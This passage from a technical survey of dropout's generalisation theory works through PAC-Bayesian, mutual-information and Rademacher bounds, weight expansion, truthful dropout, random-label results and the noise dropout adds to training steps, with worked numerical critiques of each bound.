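*A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout* (Dhayalkar, 2025) omits the Gaussian noise and applies the theorem to masks alone. The posterior applies random masks with p = 0.8 to the trained weights, and the prior applies uniformly random masks, which keep each weight with probability 1/2. Dhayalkar reports a divergence of "effectively zero" and a bound close to the test loss. However, the divergence is 0.19 per weight, or about 179,000 for the paper's network with three hidden layers of 512 units. This adds 1.2 to the bound, whereas a divergence of zero would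 add 0.005.

A more basic problem is that this prior contains the trained weights, so it depends on the training data and step 2 of the proof fails. If the theorem allowed such priors, using the same masks in both distributions would make the KL divergence zero for any weights, even weights that had memorised the training set. McAllester avoids this by centring the prior on 0.

### The training-variance bound

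The best prior would be close to wherever training is going to end up. It cannot depend on the actual training set, but it can depend on the unknown source of the data. Write Q_S for the distribution that a learning algorithm produces from a training set S, and Q̄ for the average of Q_S over all training sets of size N. McAllester's training-variance bound uses Q̄ as the prior:

average L(Q_S) ≤ [average L̂(Q_S) + (λ/N) × average KL(Q_S, Q̄)] / (1 − 1/(2λ)),

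where all averages run over training sets. The last term measures how much the learned distribution changes when the training set is a different draw from the same source. It is zero for an algorithm that ignores its data. For any other fixed prior P, the average of KL(Q_S, P) equals the average of KL(Q_S, Q̄) plus KL(Q̄, P), so no fixed prior gives a smaller charge than Q̄.

A model with one weight shows how much the choice of prior can reduce the KL term. Suppose the trained weight is Gaussian across training sets, with mean 10 and variance 1, and Q_S adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to it. With a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1, the KL term averages (10² + 1)/2 = 50.5. With Q̄ as the prior, which is Gaussian with mean 10 and variance 2, it averages ½ ln 2, about 0.35. With Q̄, the KL term grows with the variance of the trained weight across training sets and doesn't depend on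 its mean.

The same idea applies to McAllester's dropout posterior. Centring its prior on the average trained weights instead of 0 makes the average KL divergence p/2 times the sum of the weights' variances over training sets. The corresponding term in the training-variance bound is no larger. Dropout could then lower the bound in two ways, through the factor p and by making the trained weights vary less. It reduces this variance in linear regression, where it shrinks the estimates, but the theorem does not establish that it does so in a deep network.

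The bound is hard to use because nobody can compute Q̄. Estimating the bound would require many fresh training sets, and then estimating the divergence between distributions over perhaps millions of weights. Measuring mask variance takes only one trained network and a set of inputs, and other bounds use it.

The training-variance bound also does not point to a training method, because no formula is known for the algorithm that minimises it. For the PAC-Bayesian bound with a fixed prior, the minimising Q is known, and it gives each set of weights a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−N × training loss/λ). McAllester shows that the average test loss of weights drawn from this Q is at most 1/(1 − 2/λ) times their average training loss, or 1.25 times for λ = 10. He describes the analysis as loose, and dropout training is a different method.

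McAllester thought the bound seemed to favour methods that reduce variance, such as bagging. But experiments by Warde-Farley and colleagues suggest that bagging alone does not account for dropout. In the abstract of a talk posted as *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Dropouts* (VideoLectures, 2014), McAllester called the variance bound "opaque" and wrote that a compelling variance-based analysis of dropout "remains an open problem".

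### Why a small loss variance helps little

A network's average loss is easy to estimate when its loss variance is small, so a small variance might give a tighter bound. McAllester works out the most favourable case, where the loss variance on the training set is exactly zero.

His theorem concerns a list of networks fixed in advance, in which each network h has a prior probability P(h). The charge for choosing h is then ln(1/P(h)) in place of the divergence. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network with the same loss on all training examples satisfies

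L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(N − 1).

With λ = 1, the general bound is at most about twice as large as the other bound. For example, if the penalty for choosing h is 5,000, N = 60,000 and the training loss is zero, the general bound is 0.167 and the other is 0.083.

The limit comes from rare bad examples. Suppose a network has a loss of 1 on one new example in 20,000 and 0 on the rest. A training set of 60,000 examples contains none of the bad ones about 5% of the time, and the measured loss variance is then zero. When training chooses among many networks, some will have zero training loss by luck even though they fail on new examples much more often than this. An argument that dropout makes the loss more even across examples could therefore improve a bound of this type by a factor of about 2 at most.

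### How much the weights reveal about the training set

The average of KL(Q_S, Q̄) in the training-variance bound is the mutual information between the training set and the weights, which measures how much one can learn about the training set from the weights. Mutual information is defined as the KL divergence from the joint distribution of the two to the product of their separate distributions. Since Q̄ is the distribution of the weights when the training set is unknown, this divergence equals the average of KL(Q_S, Q̄). If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the average generalisation gap is at most √(I/(2N)), where I is the mutual information. With N = 60,000, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only if I is at most 1,200.

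*The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) gives a tighter version of the bound that measures the information about each training example separately. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) treats low mutual information as a sign that training produces stable results across training sets, and suggests that dropout, gradient noise and data augmentation work by reducing it. This would explain why dropout improves generalisation if someone could show that dropout reduces the information enough.

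*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the randomness in plain stochastic gradient descent may come only from the initial weights and the choice and order of the batches. Most work therefore adds real or imaginary noise for the sake of the proof. The resulting bounds can be much larger than the true generalisation gap. *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2025) considers data with only two possible examples, each equally likely. A network can do badly on new data only if one of the two is missing from the training set of N examples, which has probability 2 × 2⁻ᴺ. The true gap is therefore of order 2⁻ᴺ, but mutual-information methods give a bound of order 1/N. For N = 20, ignoring constants, the bound is 0.05 and the true gap is about one in a million.

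A bound can also change in the opposite direction from the generalisation gap. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) compares an earlier information-theoretic bound with the measured gap of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. As the batches get smaller, the gap narrows but the bound grows.

Dropout research also studies a different mutual information, between an input and a hidden layer's response to it. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that this quantity is finite when dropout multiplies units by suitable continuous noise. The result is about how much information a layer keeps about its input, not how much the weights keep about the training set.

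He, Yu and Goldfeld (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, bring dropout into the bound on the gap directly. For a loss between 0 and 1, their bound on the average gap is the average over training examples of

√(½(c × A + B)),

where A is the information that the weights carry about the example's input once its label is known, and B is the information that they carry about its label. The factor c multiplies together one term for each layer with dropout, 1 − qᵐ for a layer of m units.

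The term c is the probability that a mask leaves at least one unit in every layer. A mask removes a whole layer of m units with probability qᵐ, and the output then no longer depends on the input. With 20 hidden layers of 5 units and q = 1/2, c is 0.53, so 47% of masks block the path from input to output. With 10 units per layer, c is 0.98, and with 100 it differs from 1 by about 10⁻²⁹. At ordinary widths, dropout therefore leaves this bound practically unchanged. It improves the bound only where masks also obstruct training.

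He and colleagues describe c as falling approximately exponentially with depth. This relies on approximating qᵐ by 1 − mp, which works only if a mask keeps far fewer than one unit on average. For m = 10 units and q = p = 1/2, qᵐ is about 0.001, but the approximation gives −4.

Their factor is a worst case over all possible distributions of the layer's inputs, and they suggest that knowing the actual inputs might improve it. They also leave open how A behaves, since it may rise or fall with the architecture and the training algorithm. In their numerical example, each weight takes one of finitely many values, and they replace A with its largest possible value. The bound is then lowest when a hidden layer has a single unit, which they attribute to this crude estimate. They bound the gap between training and new data with the masks on for both.

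### Weight expansion

Jin and colleagues start from the version of the PAC-Bayesian bound without λ and look for a part of the divergence that dropout might reduce. They use a Gaussian distribution centred on each layer's trained weights, in which weights may be correlated. The **weight volume** of a layer is the determinant of the correlation matrix of its weights. It is 1 if the weights are uncorrelated and 0 if some weights determine another exactly. For two weights with correlation r it is 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.9 gives a volume of 0.19.

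They assume that the prior is an uncorrelated Gaussian centred on the initial weights, and that every weight has the same variance σ² in the prior and the posterior. The divergence is then half the sum, over layers, of

(squared distance the weights moved)/σ² + ln(1/volume).

A larger volume lowers the divergence and tightens the bound. Jin and colleagues call an increase in the volume "weight expansion" and argue that dropout causes it.

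The argument covers one training step, in which dropout multiplies the updates for different units by independent factors of 0 or 1/p. Each factor has mean 1, so the covariance between two units' updates does not change, but the variance of each update grows by a factor of at least 1/p. The correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, therefore falls to at most p times its former value, and this makes the weights less correlated too.

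This argument has two limitations. Dropout lowers the correlation here by adding gradient variance, but the formula for the divergence fixes the variance of every weight at σ², so it includes the effect of the lower correlation but not of the added variance. The argument also treats a dropout update as an ordinary update multiplied by a mask. That is close to random gradient masking, which does not regularise linear regression.

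Jin and colleagues tested the idea on VGG networks, a family of deep image classifiers, and estimated the volume by sampling weights near the trained ones. A different estimate, from the curvature of the loss, gave a similar pattern. The gap in the table is the difference between test and training loss:

| Data and network | Volume without dropout | Volume with dropout | Gap without dropout | Gap with dropout |
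|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 11 layers | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 layers | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, 19 layers | 0.04 | 0.12 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100, 11 layers | 0.07 | 0.14 | 3.12 | 2.16 |
| CIFAR-100, 16 layers | 0.06 | 0.14 | 3.75 | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-100, 19 layers | 0.04 | 0.12 | 4.48 | 0.44 |

Dropout raised the volume and narrowed the generalisation gap in every case. In the 16-layer network, the volume rose steadily as the drop probability went from 0 to 0.45, while the gap on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.86 to 0.16. The experiments stopped at 0.45 because heavier dropout worsens the fit to the training data so much that a small gap no longer indicates a good network.

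The volume does not explain how much the gap narrows. Among the networks with dropout, the 19-layer ones have the smallest volumes and also the smallest gaps. The change in volume is also too small to matter in the bound. Raising the volume from 0.05 to 0.12 lowers the divergence by 0.44, or by 7 if the same increase occurs in each of 16 layers. With 50,000 training examples and a divergence of 5,000, a reduction of 7 lowers the bound by 0.0002, while the measured gap fell by 0.57.

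In a broader comparison, they trained 864 networks with various settings and scored several measures by their mutual information with the generalisation gap across networks. For VGG-like networks on CIFAR-10, the measures that include the volume scored about 0.04, and the best of the others scored 0.004. But the measures that include the volume scored about 0.6 for predicting the drop probability, so they track dropout much more closely than generalisation.

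Jin and colleagues also tried to change the volume without dropout, by adding noise during training that was designed to make the weights less correlated. On four image data sets, this noise increased the volume and lowered the test loss, as dropout did. Networks trained with random noise on the weights had a smaller volume and a higher test loss, but the researchers kept only the runs with this noise in which the volume shrank. The experiment supports a link between volume and generalisation, but each kind of noise also changes the network's predictions during training, so the change in volume may not be what changes the loss. Jin and colleagues also report that weight decay and batch normalisation improve generalisation without increasing the volume.

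## Bounds built on the variance that masks cause in the output

The variance that masks cause in the output is easy to measure on one trained network, unlike the training-set variance in McAllester's bound. Mou et al. and Arora et al. each built generalisation bounds on this mask variance, partly to avoid the assumption in earlier bounds that the weights are small.

### Early bounds that assume small weights

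*Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect* (Wan, Zeiler and colleagues, 2013) introduces a variant of dropout that removes individual weights instead of whole units, and derives a bound for both methods. *Dropout Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao and Zhou, 2014) reports that the complexity term in that bound falls in proportion to the keep probability p, and proves much larger reductions for deep networks.

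Gao and Zhou treat the masks as part of the data. Each training example comes with its own mask, and the Rademacher complexity measures how well masked networks can fit random signs. Take a linear model whose weight vector has length at most B, with inputs of length at most A. For a given set of signs, the best weight vector points along the signed sum of the masked inputs, and the agreement is B/N times the length of that sum. The signs make the terms uncorrelated, so the mean squared length of the sum is the sum of the squared lengths of the masked inputs. A mask keeps a fraction p of an input's squared length on average, which gives

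complexity ≤ AB√(p/N).

For k hidden layers of ReLU units, with masks on the inputs and on every hidden layer, they obtain

complexity ≤ p^((k+1)/2) × (product of the layers' weight limits) × A/√N.

With p = 1/2, the first factor is 1/2 for one hidden layer and 1/32 for nine. Gao and Zhou call this an exponential reduction.

Much of the reduction in the bound comes from scale. The masks in this analysis do not multiply the kept units by 1/p, so the signal gets weaker at every layer. Multiplying each of the k + 1 layers of weights by √p, without any masks, gives the same factor, p^((k+1)/2). With the usual rescaling, each of the k + 1 masks multiplies the output by another 1/p, and the factor becomes p^(−(k+1)/2). For nine hidden layers, p = 1/2 and the same limits on the weights, dropout then makes the bound 32 times larger instead of 32 times smaller.

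The bound also concerns the loss with masks on, for both new and training data. Like McAllester's complexity term, its complexity term is smallest when the masks drop everything, and Gao and Zhou leave the effect on the training loss to future work. The most serious problem is that the bound assumes a limit on the weights that dropout does not impose. In Arora and colleagues' example, a ReLU unit has a bounded penalty even though its weight vector can be arbitrarily long.

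### Subtracting the mask variance

Mou and colleagues need no limits on the weights because they put the dropout penalty inside the complexity term. For squared loss, if the average output over masks equals the full network's output, the dropout criterion is the training loss plus a penalty equal to the mask variance. They bound how far the loss on new data can exceed this criterion. Fitting accidents of the training set can therefore widen this gap only if it lowers the training loss by more than it raises the mask variance.

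Their tool is the **offset Rademacher complexity**. For each draw of random signs, the ordinary complexity takes the best agreement that any function in the class achieves. The offset version first subtracts a charge for each function:

average over signs of the largest value of (1/N) × sum over examples of [sign × f(x) − charge(f, x)].

A model with one weight shows how the penalty keeps the complexity finite without a limit on the weight, and makes it fall as 1/N instead of 1/√N. Let f = wx, where x is +1 or −1 on every example, and let the penalty be cw². Write s for the average of random sign × x over the N examples, which has mean square 1/N. With neither a penalty nor a limit on w, the complexity is infinite, because ws grows with w. If w must lie between −1 and 1, the complexity is the average size of s, about 0.8/√N, or 0.008 for N = 10,000. With the penalty instead, the complexity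 is the average of the largest value of ws − cw², which is s²/(4c). That average is 1/(4cN), or 0.0001 for c = 1/4 and the same N.

The proof for dropout has to deal with a mismatch. Write L and V for the average loss and the average mask variance on the training examples, and L′ and V′ for the same averages on a second, independent sample of the same size. The gap is L′ − L − V on average. The usual argument swaps examples between the two samples at random, so it needs the same charge on both, but the criterion contains the variance on the training examples only. A rearrangement solves this:

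−V = −¼(V + V′) + [½(V′ − V) − ¼(V + V′)].

The first part and L′ − L together give the main term of the bound, which is twice the offset complexity of the losses, with a penalty of a quarter of the mask variance. The part in square brackets gives the second term, which is the offset complexity of the variances, with a penalty of half of each network's own variance.

The second term measures how far the penalty can weaken when a network's mask variance is small on the training examples but large elsewhere. For example, if a word never occurs in the training documents, even a large weight on it adds nothing to the penalty, so dropout gives no protection against that weight.

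Mou and colleagues prove a similar theorem for classification with a bounded convex loss. The penalty in their bound is the extra loss that the masks cause. For logistic loss and small mask variance, this is roughly the output variance, weighted as in Wager and colleagues' analysis of logistic regression, so uncertain predictions count most.

### Truthful dropout

The theorem for squared loss requires that masks leave the average output unchanged, and ordinary dropout below a ReLU does not meet this condition. In an earlier example, a ReLU unit received contributions of 1 and −1, and masks raised its average output from 0 to 0.5. Such shifts can make the penalty negative, so it cannot serve as the complexity term in a bound.

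Mou and colleagues therefore propose a variant, **truthful dropout**, which works as follows:

1. Run the full network without masks and store the output u of every hidden unit.
2. Run the input through the network again. At each hidden layer, drop each weight with probability q, multiply the remaining weights by 1/p, and compute each unit's output z.
3. For each unit, toss a fair coin. On heads the unit passes on z, and on tails it passes on 2u − z, which lies equally far from u on the other side.
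4. At the output layer, drop and rescale weights in the same way, with no coin toss.

Each unit's average output is now u, whatever the distribution of z. In the example, the four masks give z = 0, 2, 0 and 0, and the coin turns the 2 into −2 half the time, so the average is 0, equal to u. However, the unit now sometimes outputs a negative number, which a ReLU unit never does.

The coin tosses also make the errors of different units in a layer uncorrelated, which allows a bound on the variance layer by layer. Let unit l in one layer have output u_l without masks and variance v_l, and let W_l be the weight from it to a unit in the next layer. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the variance of the next unit is at most the variance of its masked input sum, which is

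(1/p) × sum over l of W_l²(v_l + q u_l²).

The v_l term is noise from the layer below, and the u_l² term is new noise from dropping weights. For the unit with contributions 1 and −1 and p = 1/2, the formula gives 2, but the true variance is 1. Mou and colleagues also give a lower bound of the same form, which is smaller by a constant factor at each layer and leaves out the units that the ReLU sets to zero.

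Because the formula contains u_l², the penalty is larger for a weight that carries a stronger signal. Mou and colleagues connect this to AdaGrad, a training method that takes smaller steps for weights whose past gradients were large, and to batch normalisation. If every layer's outputs have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, the average of u_l² is the same for all units, and the penalty no longer adapts to the data. They offer this as a partial explanation of why dropout adds little when batch normalisation is already used. But an ordinary penalty on the weights, which does not adapt to the data, can also reduce overfitting, so this does not show that dropout's benefit should vanish.

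### The result for one hidden layer

Mou and colleagues work out both terms for a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of m ReLU units and one output. Let S be the table of average products of pairs of input features, and D the same table with everything off the diagonal set to zero. The complexity part of the bound is of the order of

(m/N) × trace of (S + D)⁻¹S,

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. A further term of order 1/√N comes from the randomness of the sample and does not depend on the network.

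The trace measures how many directions the inputs vary in. It is d/2 if the features are uncorrelated and d/(d + 1) if they are all copies of one feature, and it never exceeds the number of independent directions in the data. In the worst case, the complexity part of the bound is therefore of the order of md/N, the number of weights divided by the number of examples. For a network with 1,000 hidden units trained on MNIST, which has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, md/N is about 13. The bound is then vacuous, because squared loss cannot exceed 4 when outputs and targets lie between −1 and 1. If the images varied in only ten directions, the complexity part would be about 0.17, before the constants.

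The theorem needs no limit on the weights, but it requires the output to stay below a fixed constant. Its noise also differs slightly from that of true dropout. The lower bound on the variance leaves out inactive units, so Mou and colleagues replace the variance with an idealised one that counts every unit, which would require adding Gaussian noise to units that the ReLU has switched off. The masks remove weights, as in DropConnect, rather than units. The concrete result is for squared loss.

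The experiments test truthful dropout and not the bound. The table gives error rates on test images:

| Data and network | No dropout | Ordinary dropout | Truthful dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.78% | 1.53% | 1.60% |
| MNIST, shallow convolutional | 1.16% | 0.81% | 0.99% |
| CIFAR-10, deep convolutional | 9.86% | 8.39% | 8.20% |

Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Truthful dropout kept about 70% of ordinary dropout's benefit in the first row, half in the second and slightly more than 100% in the third. Dropout can therefore help without shifting the average output, at least in these networks. The MNIST differences are small, since 0.07 percentage points is seven images out of 10,000.

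### Which loss the bound compares with

Mou and colleagues bound the difference between the loss on new data and the dropout criterion, which is the training loss plus a penalty. Their bound shrinks at a rate of 1/N, but the generalisation gap need not, because, as Arora and colleagues point out, the penalty does not vanish as the training set grows. Suppose the training loss is 0.01, the penalty is 0.10, and the bound allows a difference of 0.02 from the criterion. The loss on new data is then at most 0.13. With unlimited data the allowed difference falls to 0, but the limit on the loss only falls to 0.11, so the guaranteed gap is still 0.10. Guaranteeing a gap of order 1/√N would require lowering the drop probability in proportion to 1/√N, but practitioners often leave it at 0.5.

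The bound still limits the loss on new data, and according to the bound, a low dropout criterion is good evidence that this loss is low. But a fast rate is easier to get when the bound compares the loss on new data with a training loss that is harder to reduce. The same applies to Jain and colleagues' result for linear models, where the 1/N rate held only for the loss with masks applied.

### Capping the mask variance

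Arora and colleagues bound the ordinary generalisation gap for a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units, one output, and masks on the hidden units. The flow of a unit is the absolute value of its outgoing weight times the root mean square of its output, here taken over the data distribution and not just the training set. If T is the sum of the squared flows, the expected penalty is (q/p)T. The sum of the flows, α, is at most √(mT), with equality when all units have the same flow, so limiting the penalty also limits α.

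To turn a limit on α into a limit on complexity, they need a condition on the inputs, because a ReLU can hide a large weight. A unit whose input sum is almost always negative has a tiny output and adds almost nothing to the penalty, however long its weight vector. **Retentivity** rules this out. The inputs are β-retentive if, for every weight vector v,

mean of max(0, v·x)² ≥ β × mean of (v·x)²,

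where v·x is the unit's input sum. The ReLU must, in other words, preserve at least a fraction β of the mean square. The fraction cannot exceed 1/2, since what the ReLU removes for v it keeps for −v, and it equals 1/2 if the inputs are symmetric around zero.

The proof then takes three steps.

1. The network's agreement with the random signs is a sum over units. Each term is at most the unit's flow times the agreement of the same unit rescaled to a root mean square output of 1. The complexity is therefore at most α times that of a single rescaled unit.
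2. Removing the ReLU from that unit costs a factor of at most 2. By retentivity, the linear function that remains has a mean square of at most 1/β.
3. Linear functions with mean square at most 1/β have complexity at most √(d/(βN)), where d is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary.

Together these give

Rademacher complexity ≤ 2α√(d/(βN)).

If one clips the outputs to lie between −1 and 1, the gap between the loss on new data and the ordinary training loss is at most eight times this quantity, plus a term of order 1/√N, for any drop probability.

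Image data do not satisfy the retentivity condition. Pixel values are never negative, so a unit with only negative weights never responds, and β is 0. Arora and colleagues fix this by multiplying each training image by a random sign while keeping its label. The inputs are then symmetric, β is 1/2, and the loss on real images is at most twice the loss on the symmetrised ones. They report that training on symmetrised images made no difference to performance on MNIST or on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images.

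The bound is provably close to the best possible for this class. Two ReLU units with opposite weights can compute a linear function, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. A network made of such pairs has a penalty T equal to 2/m times the mean square of its output, so a limit on T still allows every linear function with a mean square of up to mT/2. The complexity of the class is therefore at least a constant times √(mT) × √(d/N). The upper bound exceeds this by a factor of order 1/√β. Getting a much smaller complexity requires using something besides the size of the penalty.

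### Linear networks and matrix completion

The same approach gives no useful bound for a two-layer linear network with one output. Dropout only scales down the least-squares solution in that network, by about 1% in the earlier example with 100 hidden units, which removes about 2% of the variance from fitting noise in every input direction. Arora and colleagues conclude that capacity control depends on the architecture. They argue that a non-linearity is enough to provide it, and so is the structure of matrix completion, in which each observation reveals one entry of a product of two matrices.

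For matrix completion they prove a guarantee. Let the true matrix have n₁ rows and at most as many columns, with entries between −1 and 1, and suppose no entry is too unlikely to appear in the sample. Let A be the number of columns in the factors times the sum of squares that the dropout penalty multiplies by q/p. At a good minimum, A is close to the squared weighted trace norm of the learned matrix. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error on new entries, with predictions clipped to the same range, is at most the training error plus

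8√((2A n₁ ln n₁ + ¼ ln(2/δ))/N).

MovieLens has 72,000 users and 10 million ratings. Training on all the ratings would make the added term about 3.2√A. Predicting 0 for every entry gives an error of at most 1, so the bound is informative only if A is below about 0.1. Since the squared trace norm is at least the mean square of the predicted entries, their root mean square would have to be about 0.3 or less on a scale from −1 to 1. The bound is therefore close to vacuous even on a data set where dropout clearly helped. Arora and colleagues also give a version that falls as 1/N when some matrix with a small trace norm fits the data perfectly, but it contains an unspecified constant and the cube of ln N.

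### How well the bound tracks the measured gap

Arora and colleagues compared the bound with their experiments on the MNIST digits 4 and 7. They plotted α/√N, the part of the bound that depends on the network, against the width of the hidden layer for each drop probability. The drop probabilities that gave smaller values of α/√N also gave smaller generalisation gaps. They also trained convolutional networks, which their theorem does not cover, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with dropout on the top hidden layer only and widths from 32 to 4,096 units. The generalisation gap correlated well with √(m × penalty/N) in these networks too.

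The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both quantities depend on the drop probability and the width, the two settings the researchers varied, so they could change together without one causing the other. Jin and colleagues' weight volume also changed with dropout, but it hardly predicted the size of the gap once other settings varied.

A calculation with realistic numbers shows how loose the bound is. In Arora and colleagues' plots for the two digits, the measured gap lies between 0.005 and 0.030, and α/√N is of the order of 0.1. For symmetrised images, their theorem limits the error rate on new images to twice the training loss plus

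23 × (α/√N) × √d + 8√(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

There are about 12,000 training images of the two digits. If they vary in 400 independent directions, about half the number of pixels, the first term is 23 × 0.1 × 20 = 46. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, and it is more than a thousand times the measured gap. Even if the images varied in only one direction, the first term would be 2.3 and the bound would still be vacuous. The second term alone is about 0.09 for δ = 0.05, which is larger than any gap in the plots.

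Better constants would not solve the problem. With α/√N = 0.1, α is about 11, and the pairs of ReLU units that compute linear functions already give the class a complexity of about 1.4 before clipping. A class that can match every pattern of signs with outputs of +1 and −1 has a complexity of 1. Too many networks have a penalty this small, so a tighter guarantee would have to use the clipping or other facts about the trained network.

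### Random labels and the limits of capacity

All these bounds assume that a network does well on new data because it belongs to a class with limited capacity. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption by training several standard architectures on a standard image collection whose labels they had replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and their test error was no better than chance.

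*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this matters for the capacity account. Random labels force the error on new data to be high. If the networks that training can reach formed a simple class, the gap between training and test error would have to be small, so the training error would also be high, but it was close to zero. A class that fits random labels has a Rademacher complexity of about 1, and *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes that the resulting bound is trivial. Nobody can compute the complexity of a real network exactly, because it would take a separate training run for each of the 2ᴺ patterns of signs, but fitting even one random pattern strongly suggests that the complexity is high.

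Zhang and colleagues also concluded that weight decay, dropout and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples) may improve performance on new data, but that using them is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the error. Networks often did well without any of them.

This result rules out the architecture's capacity as the explanation, but not the capacity of a smaller set of networks that dropout might favour. Arora and colleagues' bound depends on the trained network's penalty. If fitting random labels requires a much larger penalty than fitting true ones, a limit on the penalty can exclude networks that fit random labels and allow those that fit true ones, even though the architecture can fit both. The question is whether the two penalties differ by enough.

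A simple argument suggests that a small dropout penalty is little evidence of low capacity when the layer is wide. Take a network that fits random labels exactly, and let the masks act on its last hidden layer. Duplicating every unit in that layer and halving the outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the penalty, as Cavazza and colleagues found for matrix factorisation. With enough copies, the dropout criterion gets as close to zero as one likes while the network still fits the random labels. The copies leave α unchanged, since it adds the flows without squaring them. Because copying shrinks the penalty but not α, the width m has to appear next to the penalty in Arora and colleagues' bound.

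Researchers have since tried several ways around the random-label result. *Learning in the Right Directions* (2026) lists margin bounds that depend on the size of the weight matrices, PAC-Bayesian bounds optimised until they are no longer vacuous, and Rademacher bounds for classes that depend on the training algorithm and the data. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, Rademacher bounds based on the size of the weights are not tight enough to describe how networks generalise. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) discusses the fat-shattering dimension, which counts how many examples a class can fit with arbitrary labels by at least a given margin. A class might fit random labels only by tiny margins and real labels by large ones, and a bound could use that difference. The dimension is hard to compute for a general neural network.

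The fully connected network in Mou and colleagues' table classified 98.2% of test digits correctly without dropout and 98.5% with it. A theory of dropout has to explain this difference, whereas a capacity bound limits the whole generalisation gap. Even a tight upper limit on the gap with dropout does not show that the gap would have been larger without it. Showing that also requires a lower limit on the gap of the network trained without dropout, and none of these papers provides one.

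### Whether the bounds can choose the drop probability

Bounds could still be useful if they helped people choose a good drop probability before training. Gao and Zhou's complexity term doesn't help, because it falls steadily as the drop probability rises. Mou and colleagues' result for one hidden layer doesn't help either, because the idealised variance contains neither p nor q. In Arora and colleagues' bound, the drop probability matters only through its effect on α, the sum of the flows after training. They argue that stronger dropout should give a smaller α and check this by experiment. They found the best drop probabilities for MovieLens by trying four values and comparing the errors on held-out ratings.

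Mou and colleagues' general theorem does contain the drop probability, and the one-weight model shows what it would recommend. With dropout on the input, the penalty is (q/p)w². If outputs stay within 1 of the targets, the main complexity term is 8(p/q)/N, and the second term is negligible because every x² is 1. More dropout raises the penalty and lowers the complexity. For weak dropout, the sum is lowest at

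q/p = √(8/N)/|w|.

For N = 10,000 and w = 1, this is a drop probability of about 0.028. In the earlier formula for linear regression, the expected squared error of the weight is q²w² + p²V, where V is the variance of its least-squares estimate. This error is lowest at q/p = V/w². Here V is at most 0.0001, so the best drop probability is also at most 0.0001, and the value from the bound is more than 200 times too high. The ratio between the two grows with the size of the training set, because the value from the bound falls as 1/√N and the best value falls as 1/N.

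In *LocalDrop*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried to use a bound more directly in training. They derived an upper bound on the local Rademacher complexity, which measures only a restricted part of the function class, such as functions with small error, and turned it into a penalty for fully connected and convolutional networks. The penalty contains both the weight matrices and the drop rates, so training can adjust the drop rates too. But the rates that minimise the bound are the best ones only if the bound changes with the drop rate in the same way as the error does, and in the one-weight model above it does not.

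## The noise that dropout adds to each training step

Each training step draws one mask per example, so it follows the gradient of the dropout criterion only on average. The deviation from that average is the zero-mean noise that Chizat and colleagues separate out. In *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) call the penalty's influence the explicit effect of dropout and the noise's influence the implicit effect. Penalty formulas and capacity bounds cover only the explicit effect.

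A single dropout step can move the weights even where the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel, as happens in linear regression with two identical features. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Dropout Algorithm* (2023) describes the path of the weights as a continuous random process, in which the loss plus the penalty sets the average direction and the covariance of the noise sets the size of the fluctuations.

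### Separating the penalty from the noise

Wei and colleagues changed the noise without changing the criterion by drawing k masks for each example instead of one and averaging the k losses. This leaves the average gradient the same but divides the variance caused by the masks by k. If dropout worked only through its penalty, k would make no difference.

They trained LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and carry a memory forward, to predict the next word. The texts were Penn Treebank, with about 890,000 words and symbols, and WikiText-2, with about 2.1 million. The drop probability was 0.4. The score is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 74 means that the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 74 equally likely words. The table gives the best perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better:

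| Training method | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 122.2 | 144.1 |
| Weight decay, tuned | 112.0 | 137.5 |
| Dropout, 32 masks per example | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| Dropout, 8 masks per example | 83.8 | 95.9 |
| Ordinary dropout, 1 mask per example | 73.8 | 91.0 |
| Dropout, 8 masks, plus substitute noise | 74.5 | 90.9 |
| Approximate penalty alone | 84.5 | 92.3 |
| Approximate penalty plus substitute noise | 73.0 | 84.6 |

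With 32 masks the noise is small, and dropout keeps about two thirds of its benefit on Penn Treebank and about 85% on WikiText-2. The rest of the benefit depends on the noise. To check this, Wei and colleagues trained with four masks and added back the missing noise, using the difference between the gradients under two independent masks. This difference averages to zero, and they scaled it to restore the original variance. The perplexity returned to that of ordinary dropout.

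All these runs used the same learning rate, a default from published code. A run with less noise might do better at a different rate, so part of the drop in performance from averaging masks could come from a poorly matched learning rate.

### Replacing dropout with formulas

Wei and colleagues then looked for formulas that could replace the masks. Suppose that dropout acts on a layer whose unit j outputs hⱼ. A mask changes this output by a random amount with mean 0 and variance (q/p)hⱼ². Expanding the loss to second order in these changes gives

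penalty on one example ≈ ½(q/p) × sum over units of hⱼ² × (second derivative of the loss with respect to hⱼ).

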